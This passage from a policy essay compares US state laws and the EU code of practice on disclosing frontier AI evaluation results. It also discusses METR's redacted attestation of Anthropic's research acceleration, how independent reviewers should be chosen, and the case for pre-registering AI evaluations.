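A "summary" of results may also contain very little. A developer could say that it tested its model's knowledge of biological weapons and judged the risk low, and this would arguably summarise both the assessment and the result without giving a number. The law encourages developers to match industry best practice but does not require it, so they can ignore STREAM.

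SB 53's ban on misleading statements could turn out to be the stronger rule. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that ran five biology tests, published only the three reassuring ones and called the risk low might break the law even if every published score was correct. Only the state's attorney general can sue, though, and would have to learn about the other two tests. An employee could disclose them, because the law protects staff responsible for addressing such risks when they report a violation.

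Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely following those of California and New York. All three laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

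| Rule | What the public gets | What goes to a regulator | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework, and transparency reports on California's pattern | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
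| Illinois, SB 315 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and outsiders' involvement, and redacted audit reports | Copies of the audit reports | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A summarised model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risks, with a high-level account of results | All relevant evaluation results, with methods and samples | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

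The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most powerful models and calls for far more detail than any of the American laws. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks. They also explain how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's performance, and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other model versions and settings. They include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more.

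That is close to what STREAM recommends for a public model report. The phrase "all results" also brings it closer than any of the other rules to banning selective reporting, although the developer still judges which results are relevant. But the public is entitled only to the summary, so readers in the EU may learn no more than readers in California.

The penalties differ greatly too. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $300 million in the EU.

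Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires this. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had run every test it promised and published a summary on time, even if the tests were far too easy.

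### How METR attested to evidence that readers can't see

Until those audits begin, outside checks on evidence that developers keep private are mostly voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed example of this approach, though it examined the speed of AI progress at the company rather than one model's score.

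*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it checked Anthropic's records but did not rerun its tests.

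METR then did its own analysis, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic then reviewed the text, with the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

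Finally, METR published the attestation itself. Its agreement allowed it to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on that material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is more convincing here than it would be for most evaluations, because evidence about what speeds up AI research could be close to instructions for speeding it up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether every redaction was needed.

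### What a reader can still conclude

Readers have to take some claims on trust more than others. The published part of the case for acceleration relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Like many margins on AI scores, this interval is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

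A reader who trusts METR to report numbers honestly, but not to interpret them, can conclude that progress on these benchmarks has sped up by a factor of between 1.1 and nearly 3. To settle on "about twice", the reader must also trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence.

METR's other conclusions depend more on that trust. It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but some of the evidence it used to weigh rival explanations is missing. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so readers have little besides METR's word on that question.

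Attestation was most useful where METR could compare a public document with its private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

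The public sentence may well have been true, but its wording mattered because a factor of two was relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not have raised that objection from the public report alone.

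### Who chooses the reviewer, and what may the reviewer say?

Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer. It did not pay METR, which says it is funded by donations, but it did provide free use of its models for the work. Access makes a reviewer more dependent on a developer than money does, because a reviewer that offends the developer may not be invited back and would then have nothing to review.

Two months before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and that an accountant with METR's social ties to the company would have to step aside. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. It has also written that it never intended to claim "to have audited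 anything".

METR's published reviews are some evidence that it does not just tell Anthropic what Anthropic wants to hear. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk. METR's assurances are harder for readers to check than its criticisms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four developers, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions beyond the cases it pointed out, and readers have to take that on trust.

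Paying reviewers differently can change what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some plants instead got an auditor who was picked at random, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise rechecks. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but rechecks found that 59% did. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and their plants later polluted less.

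The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. It still gives reason for concern about Illinois, where the developer hires its auditor. A state could assign auditors at random and charge developers a fee to cover the cost, but only a handful of organisations can currently do this work, so there would be few to choose from.

A reviewer's freedom to criticise redactions varies between agreements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February risk report, stated that METR had not considered whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate. In an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part or blocked publication. Anthropic did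 neither. The November terms were better, but the rights METR lists don't expressly include saying that a redaction misleads readers.

Suppose a reviewer sees five measures of a model's danger. The developer allows publication of the two that look reassuring and redacts the three that look alarming. Under terms like those of November, the reviewer could warn that its findings depended on missing evidence, but readers wouldn't know whether that evidence was more or less alarming than what was published. Future agreements should let the reviewer state, without the developer's approval, whether the withheld material would make a reader more or less worried. The reviewer would usually need only one word, which would seldom reveal a trade secret.

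Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants to go further. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not to answer hard scientific questions correctly. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Where publication would do real harm, a government could read the full version instead. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

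### Registering evaluations before anyone runs them

Reviewers can't verify a test they haven't been told about. Medicine had the same problem with unpublished drug trials and dealt with it by asking researchers to register each trial publicly before it began.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's own record of 74 trials. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in journals, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and 3 appeared as negative. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have seen apparently positive results in 94% of trials (48 of 51), although the agency considered only 51% (38 of 74) positive. The researchers could find this gap only because a regulator had a record of the trials regardless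 of their results.

Clinical trial registration spread once leading medical journals announced that, from 2005, they would no longer publish unregistered trials. Entries in the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year.

The evidence on registering clinical trials is encouraging, with reservations. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute showed a significant benefit before 2000, when registration became standard for them. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other research practices changed over the same years, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that in 46 of 147 properly registered trials, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were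 legally due on the American register. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined those responsible for the rest more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone.

A register of AI evaluations would address a similar temptation. Suppose a developer treats a score of 55% or more on a 100-item weapons test as a sign of danger, and its model would average 57% over many such tests. The model has about a 31% chance of scoring below 55% on any one test by luck. If the developer can run four tests, each with fresh items, without disclosing how many it ran, the chance that at least one score falls below 55% rises to about 77%. A register would show that the developer had run four tests.

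An entry could name the model version, the test, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the grader and the score that would count as dangerous. It could stay sealed until the model's release to protect the developer's plans. Developers would need to register only the evaluations they intend to rely on in deciding whether to release a model or in advertising it. Plans will sometimes change for good reasons. When Starace's comparison of scaffolds departed from its plan, readers could see where because the plan had been published.

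Cheating a register would be much easier for AI developers than for drug companies. A drug company can hardly enrol several hundred patients in secret, but a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score, and only then register the test. The best protection is for an independent body to hold the test items and release them, or run the test itself, only after the developer has registered it. The body's records would then show every attempt. For public benchmarks, which anyone can download, a register would depend on the developer's honesty and on employees willing to report a breach.

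AI also lacks a gatekeeper like medicine's journals, because developers can publish a score without a journal. The EU's AI Office is better placed than most to take on that role. Signatories of the code must already give it all their relevant results, so it could publish the number of results missing from the entries without revealing what any test contained.
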